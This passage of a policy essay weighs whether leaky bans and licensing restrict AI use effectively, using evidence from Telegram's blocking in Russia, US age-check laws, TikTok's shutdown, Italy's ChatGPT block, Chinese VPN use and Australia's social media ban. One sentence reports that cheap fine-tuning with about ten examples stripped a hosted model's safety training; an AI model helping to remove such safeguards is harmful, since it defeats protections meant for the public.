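Established companies may shape a licensing system to keep out competitors. Even without bribery, they can do this by supporting rules with high fixed costs, which are easier for large companies to bear. A compliance department that costs $200,000 a year takes 20 percent of revenue at a company with $1 million in annual revenue, but 0.02 percent at one with $1 billion. Lighter duties for small firms can reduce this advantage.

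The Dutch gambling market has become less concentrated under licensing. In December 2025 it had 31 licensees, and the three largest took between 30 and 40 percent of licensed revenue, compared with between 45 and 55 percent a year earlier. Licensing therefore doesn't have to entrench the largest firms. But these figures don't show who influenced the rules, and training a leading AI model costs far more than opening a gambling site.

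Political leverage is harder to prevent, because it comes from the same power that makes licensing useful. A company that fears losing its license will follow safety conditions, but it may also hesitate to criticize the minister who controls it. An official can punish a company by leaving its application unanswered. Vague criteria make this easier. SIPRI notes that governments already disagree about when software counts as "specially designed" for a controlled item, which can determine whether an exporter needs a license.

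General licenses reduce this danger because companies that meet the published conditions don't need an official's approval. For individual licenses, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a quick appeal would help. In the Netherlands, the operator Hillside asked a court to suspend a binding instruction from the regulator. The judge refused on January 16, but Hillside got a court to consider its request six days before the regulator published the instruction (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026). The appeal has to be quick because an AI company that waits two years for a ruling may have lost its customers by then.

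Another objection is that licensing makes a harmful activity respectable. Dutch figures on gambling problems give some cause for concern. In surveys, the share of online gamblers at high risk of addiction stayed at 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the share at moderate risk rose from 9 to 11 percent. Eighteen-year-olds' share of licensed accounts is 2.5 times their share of the adult population. These figures don't show that licensing caused the harm, because we don't know what they would have been if the Netherlands had kept its ban.

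Supporters can answer that a license permits particular users to do particular things, and that the government can refuse everything else. This works when people agree on what to refuse. SIPRI says existing treaties give officials clear guidance on denying licenses for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but that there is no agreed list of military uses of AI that call for special restrictions. Without one, licensing officers would have to decide case by case which uses to restrict. Licensing makes most sense for a technology that is dangerous only when certain people use it or when it is used for certain purposes. If every use is unacceptable, there is nobody to license, and the government has to decide whether a ban that some people will evade is better than no ban.

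## The case for dropping the rule

A ban that some people evade is worse than no ban if it does more harm than it prevents. Critics of such bans usually start with the harm to people who obey. A hospital in Shanghai that respects Anthropic's terms goes without Claude, while another across town buys access from a reseller. The hospital that obeys ends up with worse software, and nobody is safer unless Anthropic had a reason to fear that hospital.

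Critics also argue that a ban hides the activity it was meant to control, because people who evade it disguise themselves or move to services that keep no records. A ban can also hide the activity from parents, since a child who isn't supposed to be on social media, as in Australia, has less reason to tell them what happens there.

A rule that fails in public may also weaken respect for other rules. An engineer who has bought from a reseller for a year without trouble may conclude that Anthropic's ban on hacking isn't serious either. Russian advertisers are a partial example. *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) reports that Russia's antimonopoly service declared in March 2026 that advertising on Telegram was already illegal. *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (CNews, 2026) reports that by June advertisers were raising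 their Telegram budgets because officials had not started fining anyone. A rule without fines didn't deter these companies, but their case doesn't show whether they now take other laws, such as tax law, less seriously.

Finally, officials may mistake the rule for protection and neglect better defenses. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that relying too heavily on nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep a technology out of the wrong hands, could weaken American security. It says security increasingly depends on whether people can harden and monitor the systems they already use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) makes a similar case for AI models that detect phishing emails, card fraud and malicious DNA designs, but it proposes using them alongside export controls, so it isn't an argument for repeal.

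### Whether restrictions push AI use out of sight

According to the displacement argument, a restriction moves an activity somewhere harder to observe instead of stopping it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, applies this argument to models that anyone can download. He expects that restricting these models without offering a supervised alternative would increase informal use that employers and regulators can't see, deepen dependence on foreign cloud companies, and shift demand to suppliers outside Western rules. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries especially about poorer countries. He notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialized chips that large models need. A ministry elsewhere often has to choose between running a small downloaded model on its own servers and sending its data abroad.

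His evidence shows that people can get around restrictions, but not that restrictions increase unobserved use. He cites a smuggling network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The network got around a rule about chips, but without that rule the same buyers might have bought many more. He also points out that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on home computers. But people could lawfully download most of those models, so a ban on downloading can't explain their growth.

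The paper's closest evidence of displacement is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. Of these leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees at their organizations were using prohibited public AI tools. The figure mixes suspicion with evidence, counts a company with one offender the same as a company with thousands, and has no baseline. If half of a company's staff used these tools before a ban and one in fifty did afterwards, the company would still be among the 69 percent, even though the ban had greatly reduced use. Gomes's conclusion also mentions users switching to hosted models across borders, but the paper doesn't measure this. To establish displacement, researchers would need to count both monitored and unmonitored use before and after a restriction, preferably with a similar place that had no restriction for comparison.

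Even where displacement happens, the restriction may still be worth having. Suppose ten dangerous people use a hosted model and the developer's monitoring stops four, so six succeed. If the developer then bans the whole group and three give up, the other seven succeed through unmonitored routes, and the ban has made things worse. If five give up, only five succeed, and the ban has helped. The ban helps when it makes more of the dangerous users give up than monitoring would have stopped. This assumes that evaders get an equally good model and that nobody monitors them. If the substitute is weaker, or the developer can still see some of what happens on a reseller's accounts, the ban looks better.

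For the same reason, the displacement argument is weaker for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Nobody monitors a model running on a private computer, so restricting downloads can't reduce monitoring much, except where people run the model through a cloud company that keeps records. Blocking an engineer in Beijing from using Claude reduces it more, because Anthropic could otherwise have seen what she did with it.

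Gomes also objects to restricting downloads because hosted models have a similar weakness. In a 2024 experiment he cites, researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to undo a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks hosting alone makes a model safe, but OpenAI can screen what customers submit to that service or shut it down.

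Despite his title, Gomes doesn't advocate simply dropping the rules. He accepts that access limits, licenses and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and says the gain from dropping them depends on having an alternative. His alternative is to let model weights circulate but build controls into chips that would record large training runs and report at intervals to an overseer. He acknowledges that existing chips without these controls would keep working for years.

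### Spending the time on defenses

Most plans for managing AI risk try to influence which systems companies develop and how those systems spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that this gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it obstructs good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to work on adaptation as well, which they define as reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. They called adaptation a complement to such plans, so their work doesn't imply that governments should repeal anything.

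The AI policy researcher Helen Toner went further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) and argued that a long-term attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would both fail and damage freedom. Her reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, matching it gets much cheaper. A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, while a policy against terrorists has to restrict a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, that a growing number of people can afford.

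Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a similar argument, that nuclear nonproliferation was extremely costly but at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Figures that Gomes takes from Stanford's AI Index support Toner's point. They show that running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Large models such as Kimi still need expensive hardware, but if Toner is right, that obstacle shrinks over time for any given capability.

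Toner would instead treat the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the staff of water and power companies, build new security tools with the best models, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from an attack. She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

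Her argument allows many restrictions. She supports limited efforts to delay when a capability becomes widely available, and thinks export controls on chips are more realistic when they target the frontier. She also excludes from her argument the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that. She rejects rules meant to stop misuse forever, but a temporary ban fits her approach well if people use the delay to prepare.

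The main difficulty is that the buffer may be too short. Toner, who wrote of a lag of months or years, warned that fast progress could leave too little time or that defenses could be very hard to put in place. Raschka found a lag of two to six months for several leading models, and in that time a water company might barely finish choosing a contractor. Such a short lag weakens both the case for relying on adaptation and the case for a rule whose only benefit is delay, so the choice depends on how valuable a few months would be.

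### Russia's block of Telegram

Russia blocked Telegram, gave up after two years, and then tried again with better equipment. A law required online services to give the FSB, Russia's security service, the keys to encrypted messages on request, and Telegram said it couldn't comply. On April 16, 2018, the internet regulator Roskomnadzor began enforcing a court-ordered ban.

Roskomnadzor tried to block the IP addresses (numbers that identify machines on the internet) that Telegram used. Many customers share cloud companies' addresses, so blocking one can cut off other services too. Within ten days, the regulator had blacklisted almost 18 million addresses, including some belonging to Amazon and Google, and disrupted hundreds of unrelated services, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). Those affected included many people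 who had never used Telegram. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) gave examples, including people who couldn't buy cinema tickets and dentists who couldn't scan teeth. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility, and Meduza couldn't confirm the cause of each failure, though the reported outages started after the crackdown. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) also describes "massive collateral damage".

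Telegram meanwhile kept a large Russian audience, which its founder, Pavel Durov, put at 30 million in June 2020. His own figure can't show how much the app grew during the ban without a comparable count from early 2018, but it suggests that the ban had failed to drive most people away.

On June 18, 2020, Roskomnadzor lifted its ban on Telegram without officially admitting defeat. Meduza's *Russia gives up and unblocks Telegram* (2020) quotes the regulator commending Durov's readiness to combat terrorism and extremism. Freedom House's *Russia* (2020) described the repeal as conditional on Telegram's cooperation and noted that other websites remained blocked for political reasons, so Russia kept the policy behind the ban even though it dropped one unenforceable rule.

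Russia was already building the means to enforce the policy. A 2019 law required internet providers to use a national directory of web addresses, from which the regulator can remove a site, and to install equipment that examines traffic. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* traces this effort to the failure of 2018 and says providers had finished installing the equipment by 2023. Russia then blocked or slowed other services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and many of their users moved to Telegram. The share of Russians aged 12 and over who used Telegram on an average day rose from 23 percent before the Instagram block of March 2022 to 65 percent in February 2026.

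The state turned on Telegram again in August 2025, when it began blocking calls. It slowed the whole app from February 10, 2026 (Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) gives both dates). In early April, attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN succeeded only 5 percent of the time, according to Domańska (2026), in *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs*. Three measures of what happened to its audience disagree:

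| Telegram's audience in Russia | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | about 79 million, January 2026 | 40.2 million, May 2026 | −49% |
| Monthly | almost 96 million, January 2026 | 75.7 million, June 2026 | −21% |
| Monthly, Android only | 91 million, September 2025 | 114 million, September 2026 | +26% |

The daily figures come from Antipov (2026), in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*, and the June figure from Meduza's *Kommersant: foreign messaging app audience in Russia grew 26%* (2026). They suggest that many people still open Telegram but do so less often, which is what friction would produce. The Android count, in CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp* рвануло вверх* (2026), conflicts with this. It looks high, since 114 million is more than three-quarters of Russia's population, even without iPhone users. Durov's claim in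 April of 65 million daily users through VPNs, reported by Meduza (2026), is also well above the daily audience measured a month later. The second block probably cut everyday use substantially, though the fall may not last. Re: Russia notes that earlier blocks also reduced audiences at first, before numbers stabilized or grew again.

The new block also complicates the displacement argument. Some people moved to foreign apps that Russia hadn't blocked, and the Turkish app BiP more than doubled its Russian audience in three months, to 4.3 million. Far more used Max, a messaging app that the authorities promoted and pressed organizations to join, and its daily audience reached 68.6 million in May. Max comes from VK, a company known for giving user data to the security services, so from the state's point of view, many people moved to where it could observe them better. A restriction can have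 this effect when the rule-maker controls the main substitute, but Anthropic doesn't control Kimi.

Critics of circumventable rules can find better support in the Telegram block, which most affected the audience the state had least reason to fear. In the second half of March, pro-government channels lost about 40 percent of their views and opposition channels only 17 percent, because opposition readers were more used to VPNs.

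It may also have made other blocks easier to evade. In surveys by the Levada Center, the share of Russians using VPNs stayed at around 25 percent until 2024, then reached 36 percent in early 2025, after the authorities began slowing YouTube. A VPN installed to reach one blocked service also opens others. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reported that the audiences of Instagram and Discord, which Russia also blocks, grew between January and May as Telegram's fell. This partly supports the worry that evading one rule weakens others, although the cause here is a new tool rather than a loss of respect for rules.

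Public support for Vladimir Putin's policies fell from 75.1 percent in January to 67.8 percent in early April, and Domańska attributes part of the decline to the internet restrictions. But the economy was also getting worse, and Telegram had just become much harder to reach. If the block reduced his support, the likelier reason is that it succeeded in making a service people valued harder to use.

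### What a repeal gives up

People also draw conclusions when a government drops a rule. The Washington Post's *How a Tech Company Prevailed Against The State In Putin’s Russia* (2020) treated the repeal as a company's victory over the state, although Roskomnadzor had given a reason related to terrorism. If a government dropped an AI restriction, developers might infer that the models are safe, or that they would benefit from ignoring the next rule. The government could reduce this confusion by giving a specific reason, for example that free models have caught up and the rule no longer delays anyone. That reason would be more convincing if the government had named this test for repeal when it made the rule.

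Repeal can also be hard to reverse. After 2020, Russian officials came to favor Telegram, and soldiers used it to pass on battlefield coordinates. When the state restricted the app again, it disrupted its own army and much of the economy. In an industry association's survey, 85 percent of companies called the effects of the internet restrictions "critical" or "significant". A government that reopened a hosted AI model could close it again, but by then companies might have built products on it and would lobby to keep them. The government could not take back weights that a developer had published in the meantime.

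The loss of power over large suppliers is harder to answer. In 2018 Roskomnadzor asked Amazon for help and failed to get it, even with a court order. It had more success at home. By April 2026 more than 20 websites and online shops, including Russia's largest bank, had begun restricting customers who used VPNs, after the authorities threatened to revoke the licenses of companies that refused. Repealing a restriction removes the basis for demands like these. Russians who want uncensored news would welcome that, but it would be a loss if the demand were that a cloud company stop renting AI models to a weapons laboratory.

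Supporters of repeal can meet this objection by dropping only part of the rule. The United States did something similar in 2000, when it relaxed its encryption export controls without abolishing them. A government could stop restricting individual users of AI but still forbid cloud companies to serve certain military customers. The engineer in Beijing could then open an account in her own name, and a cloud company that knowingly served the weapons laboratory would still be breaking the law.

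## How much use a leaky ban still prevents

Since January 2023, 25 American states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are at least 18, usually by asking for a government ID or credit card details. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of these states, including adults. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which have a Czech parent company, ignored the laws. A Texan could therefore keep watching by reaching Pornhub through a VPN or by going to XVideos.

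In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured how much viewing continued after Pornhub closed in some states. Their study is the best measurement so far of what a circumventable restriction prevents, because it distinguishes between the ways people get around the restriction. They used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had let the research company Comscore track them. Pornhub closed in different states at different times, so they could compare devices in a state where it had just closed with devices in states where it was still available, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after. Comscore also knew where each device's owner lived, so when a Texan used a VPN to appear to be in New York, the study still counted his browsing in Texas.

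The authors sorted the 25 most-used adult sites by whether they had restricted access, and worked out what became of the time people used to spend there:

| What happened to the time | Per 100 hours at all 25 sites | Per 100 hours at complying sites |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at sites that never complied | 50 | – |
| Stayed at complying sites, probably through VPNs | 30 | 59 |
| Moved to noncomplying sites | 10 | 21 |
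| Disappeared | 10 | 21 |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) The laws cut the total time spent on these sites by about a tenth. But half of that total was at sites that had changed nothing, where there was no reason for it to fall. At the sites that did restrict access, time spent fell by about a fifth.

These figures allow a rough guess at what would have happened if every site had obeyed, assuming visitors to XVideos would have reacted to a block as visitors to the complying sites did. The people who moved 21 hours of viewing to noncomplying sites would instead have had to use a VPN or give up. Total viewing would then have fallen by 21 to 41 percent rather than 10 percent.

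The VPN share is the least certain part of the study, which couldn't detect VPNs directly and so counted any time that remained at complying sites as circumvention. Pornhub is the clearest case of circumvention because it let nobody in, yet it kept 46 percent of its time. The other complying sites kept about 78 percent. Some of them admitted adults who passed an age check, though the researchers expect this explains little of the remaining time. Sites were also classified partly from visits in May 2026, but the usage records end in 2024, so a site could count as complying even if it began restricting access after the records end. Some of the 30 hours may therefore have involved no evasion. The 10 hours that disappeared would be unchanged, but sites with a real block would have lost more than a fifth.

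Across all the adult sites that Comscore tracks, viewing was 3 percent lower in the first month after Pornhub closed and 8 percent lower in the second, with a margin of error of about three points on the second figure. The effect of friction often wears off, but it didn't in these two months. The comparison ended after eight weeks, so it can't show whether people later installed VPNs and returned.

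The panel isn't typical of American viewers. Computers made up 87 percent of its devices, while Pornhub reports that about 92 percent of its US visits come from mobile devices. Comscore also can't track browsing in private windows, so if people had switched to them when the laws came in, the study would have counted those people as having given up. Private windows don't hide a visitor's location, though, so they don't help people get past the block, and the study found no increase in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy.

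The panel also includes only adults, while the laws are aimed at children. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers may resemble them. But viewing fell more on computers in households with children than on computers in households without. The authors consider this evidence inconclusive. The reduction they measured looks more like a drawback of the laws than a benefit, because it was entirely among adults who were legally free to watch.

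Age checks deter many adults from sites they are allowed to use. In an experiment presented at the Privacy Public Policy Conference, about 75 percent of adults who had to show a government ID didn't complete the check. One participant disliked that someone could tie her ID to what she watched. Yet when the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law in 2025, the majority called such checks a "modest burden", according to Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*.

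### What search data miss

Other researchers have studied the same laws using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states that had passed laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. After three months, searches for the largest complying site were down 51 percent, while searches for the largest noncomplying site were up 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 percent. These changes go in the same direction as those in the browsing records, and they held up across many variations of the analysis.

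The 51 percent fall at one site outweighed the 48 percent rise at the other by more than the percentages suggest, because the first site was bigger to begin with. In the browsing records, time spent on Pornhub fell 54 percent and time spent on XVideos rose 33 percent. In minutes, XVideos gained only about two-fifths of what Pornhub lost.

Google Trends is even less suited to measuring VPN use. It reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to the busiest period, and doesn't give the number of people searching. People may search for "VPN" without ever installing one, and those who already have one have no reason to search. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge in their 2025 draft, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, that a VPN masks the user's real location. If a Texan searches for Pornhub through a VPN, Google may count the search in another state, and the Texas figures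 would then fall as if she had stopped searching.

Estimates from this source also vary a lot. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, found that searches for "VPN" jumped 47 percent in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks. That jump is twice the increase Lang and colleagues found.

### The 14 hours without TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the US business. Supporters said Chinese ownership was a security risk. Donald Trump had ordered a sale in 2020. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before it took effect.

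TikTok shut down its American service late on January 18, though many users had expected to carry on with a VPN. Tomé (2025), in *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)*, tracked the shutdown using the internet company Cloudflare's data on lookups, the requests a device sends to find an app's servers. Lookups for TikTok and ByteDance's other apps fell by as much as 85 percent from the week before. Some of the remaining lookups probably came from phones where the app kept trying to connect.

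Ariel's *A VPN Won't Help You Get on TikTok* explained that most VPNs didn't help because TikTok had disabled American accounts wherever their owners appeared to be. TechRadar's *Sorry America!* (2025) relayed an expert's guess that the company had identified those accounts from details such as the phone's SIM card. Some people got back in by using a VPN to open a new account from another country. This was easy enough for viewers, but people who made videos had to upload them again and start without their followers. In Venezuela, by contrast, the government had blocked TikTok's web address without the company's help, and VPNs easily got around the block.

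Proton VPN nevertheless reported a 490 percent rise in American sign-ups over the weekend, and the review site vpnMentor reported a 1,566 percent rise in American demand for VPNs within minutes of the shutdown. Many of these people were getting a tool that wouldn't work. Such figures are weak evidence of circumvention in other cases too, because they come from companies that sell or promote VPNs, usually cover only a few hours or days, and often leave out the starting number. A rise of 1,566 percent could mean an increase from three people to 50. The *Appendix* from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, lists similar claims about Utah's age-check law and mixes downloads of one company's VPN with visits to other companies' websites.

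Other Americans tried RedNote, another Chinese app, which remained available. On the day of the shutdown, lookups for TikTok's rivals were nearly four times as high as a week earlier. Much of that surge faded when TikTok returned. Switching to RedNote would not have addressed concerns about Chinese ownership even if it had lasted.

TikTok began to come back after 14 hours, once Trump, a day before taking office, had assured its service providers that they would face no penalties. Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores for longer, but Slashdot's *TikTok's Traffic Bounces Back Despite Being Pulled Off App Stores* reported that lookups soon recovered to about 90 percent of their earlier level. Existing users already had the app, so its absence from the stores mainly affected new users.

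Trump then postponed enforcement through a series of executive orders. The last deadline was January 23, 2026 (Search Engine Journal, *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*). ByteDance signed binding agreements with three investors in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and closed the sale on January 22. The American company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each took 15 percent of the new US company, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent (Schulze, 2026, *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US*). The new company licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, and Oracle checks that the company follows the security terms.

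The ban kept Americans off TikTok for less than a day, but the threat of it led to the change of ownership that the law demanded. It is less clear whether the sale removed the security risk, since ByteDance still supplies the algorithm. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) put the price at around $14 billion, roughly what analysts thought the US business earned from advertising in one year. ByteDance accepted such a low price because it otherwise stood to lose the business altogether. Users might eventually have found ways around a ban, but ByteDance could hardly have run an American advertising business with users who connected through VPNs.

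### Suppliers that cooperate and suppliers that refuse

TikTok blocked accounts, which kept nearly everyone out. Pornhub blocked only by location and retained almost half its viewing time. XVideos blocked nobody and gained visitors from Pornhub. To estimate how badly a ban will leak, a legislature should therefore ask what each supplier would lose by applying it and how thoroughly each would do so.

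XVideos and XNXX stated their reasons openly in a banner about age checks, quoted in The Floridian's *Florida Sues Czech-Owned Porn Sites For Not Blocking Child Access*: "we already know we'll lose almost all our users in the process." The experiment with government IDs suggests that this was only a modest exaggeration. A site that complies can also lose those users to rivals that don't.

Small sites seem to have ignored the laws in large numbers. In August 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech crawled the million most popular websites, looking for 30 known age-check services. They found one on fewer than 15 percent of self-described adult sites in both Georgia and Texas. The true share may be higher, because the crawler could miss a check that appears only when someone logs in. Counting sites also understates how much viewing the laws affected, since in Brown and colleagues' records the sites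 that restricted access had accounted for about half the viewing time among the top 25. The Georgia Tech researchers also found the services on more than 500 sites when they browsed from New York, which had no such law, so some suppliers evidently apply a rule more widely than they have to.

The sites may also find it harder to refuse to comply. Brown and colleagues' records end in December 2024, when the Czech sites had faced little legal pressure. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued their operators in August 2025. In a case involving the same operators, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU countries may require age checks under certain conditions (*Information society services*, 2026). If such cases force the sites to comply, the laws could prevent much more viewing by both adults and children than they did at first.

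Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, wants governments to move age checks from websites to devices. A phone would verify its owner's age once and pass the result to any adult site. A VPN wouldn't change the age stored on the phone, so this could reduce circumvention. As Brown and colleagues point out, it wouldn't stop people from moving to a site that ignores the result.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

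Researchers have also measured the effects of a ban on an AI product. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train it. The block worked by location, and guides to getting around it soon appeared online. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied whether Italy's block on ChatGPT affected the work of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. Overall, the block made no significant difference to how much code work Italians did or how often project owners accepted their changes.

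Less experienced programmers, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two working days, though this effect then shrank, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down. The result for accepted changes held up after correcting for testing many outcomes at once, but the one for amount of output was weaker.

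Interest in bypass tools rose immediately. On the first working day of the block, Google's 100-point index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points above its expected level, and the increase faded over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured actual use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians connecting through unlisted "bridges", which are harder to block, averaged about 9 percent above the expected level that week, though ordinary Tor connections rose only slightly.

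Neither measure shows how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. Searches would have fallen quickly whether people had found a VPN that worked or decided to wait. Output may have shown no overall effect because programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding tool powered by OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT was far less useful for programming in 2023 than the leading models are now, so a similar block today would probably disrupt more work and give people a stronger reason to evade it. Employers may limit that evasion, since many forbid VPNs on work computers.

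As with TikTok, the block's clearest effect was on the supplier. It led OpenAI to answer the regulator's complaints within a month, even though any Italian with a VPN could get around it.

### Why few people in China use VPNs

China blocks Google, WhatsApp, Instagram and many other foreign services. Batke and Edelson, in *Evading the Locknet*, cite estimates that about 30 percent of Chinese internet users routinely used VPNs to reach such services in 2015 and 2018, but only about 3 percent did in 2022. Many such estimates rely on small samples or unexplained methods, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

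Batke and Edelson later got better data from a leak. *Behind the Great Firewall* (2026) analyzes documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had monitored internet traffic in the western region of Xinjiang. Between January and July 2023, only about 4 percent of the traffic crossing the region's borders went to or came from another country, so VPNs could have carried at most that share. To estimate the minimum number of VPN users, Batke and Edelson took the 48,000 internet addresses that contacted Google on an average day and roughly doubled that number to allow for missing data. The result was 100,000 people, or 0.4 percent of the population. They concluded that the true share was in the low single digits.

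Xinjiang is the most heavily policed part of China, and the authorities there have punished people just for having WhatsApp on their phones, so fear may have kept VPN use unusually low. But Batke and Edelson think that even if VPNs were two or three times as common elsewhere in China, the share would probably still be below 10 percent.

Part of the explanation is that a working VPN is hard to find. In 2017 the Chinese government began cracking down on VPNs. Ordinary users can't get them from Chinese app stores, and the government's censorship system detects and blocks many of those that people install by other means. Lantern, a foreign provider, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later. Money seems to be a small obstacle compared with that difficulty, since black-market services advertise access for between $2 and $26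 a month.

Domestic apps also leave many people with little reason to get around the ban. One VPN user told researchers that he had set up a family chat on Signal, a foreign messaging app, but his parents lost interest because everything else in their lives happened on the Chinese app WeChat. In a 2015 survey, about a fifth of Chinese internet users didn't know that sites such as Google were inaccessible. In Becker's terms, the domestic apps lower *v*, the extra value of access, and the crackdown raises *c*, the cost of evasion, but nobody has separated the two effects.

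But the substitutes don't satisfy everyone. For a few weeks in mid-2023, WhatsApp was accessible in Xinjiang despite the censorship, perhaps because of a technical change or a new bypass tool. Its user base there grew by several orders of magnitude before access ended. So even when few people evade a restriction, there may be many others who would use the service if they could reach it easily.

The national average for VPN use probably understates evasion among the engineers who want Claude. Batke and Edelson expect VPN use to be higher in provinces such as Zhejiang and Guangdong, where software engineers rely on VPNs to create and share code.

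## Whether a widely evaded ban changes social norms

On December 10, 2025, Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Most of them still use those platforms, so the ban is a direct test of signal value. Blocked access alone can't explain any change in what children and parents think is normal. Teenagers are also a promising group for this test because, unlike the engineer in Beijing, they have something to coordinate. A 14-year-old is on Snapchat largely because her friends are, so a law that gave everyone the same date to leave could have worked as the kind of focal point McAdams described.

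The law puts every duty on the platforms, which must take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. When the ban began, a company that failed to do this risked a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, but parents can't consent to an exception. The ban covers ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook, but not messaging services such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox. It applies only to accounts, so a 12-year-old who watches YouTube without logging in isn't evading the ban.

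### What changed in three months

The Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the ban and again in March and April 2026. These figures come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026):

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
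| Children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

(The last row counts only parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks.)

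Children's beliefs about their peers' social media use changed more than their own use did. The share who thought most of their peers used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while the share using a restricted platform fell by about four. Of every 100 children, 13 no longer had any account, but ten of those 13 still used the platforms without one. Many also did more of their talking on messaging services, and the share using these at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent.

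These are beliefs about what is common, and a child can think that fewer of her friends use TikTok without thinking it wrong to use it. When eSafety asked what age was right for a first account, children's answers averaged 13.6, close to the minimum of 13 that most platforms already had, and parents' averaged about 15. The first survey didn't include this question, so the answers can't show whether the law changed anyone's mind. Parents' support for the law stayed at about 68 percent.

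It is also hard to say how much of the shift in beliefs came from the law, because there was no comparison group of similar children in a country without a ban. eSafety suggests that media coverage and conversations at school may have mattered more than children's experience of losing accounts. The survey could also have missed part of the law's effect, because some young people may have changed their beliefs before they were first surveyed. Parliament had passed the law a year earlier, a national advertising campaign began in October 2025, and 92 percent of young people had already heard of the restrictions.

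The law seems to have helped parents of younger children most. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds felt less pressure to go along with other parents, while parents of 13- to 15-year-olds reported no significant change. One parent, whose older daughter had been the only girl in her group without TikTok, was glad to have "some support" in refusing it to a younger child.

But parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also became less aware of their children's social media use. Among those whose children used social media, the share who didn't know rose from 35 to 49 percent. Parents also reported fewer arguments about social media, though their children didn't, and eSafety warns that part of this drop may come from parents seeing less. This is some evidence for the critics' claim that a ban hides an activity from people who could help. It isn't conclusive, because publicity before the ban may have made parents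 unusually attentive when eSafety first surveyed them.

### How many friends have to leave first

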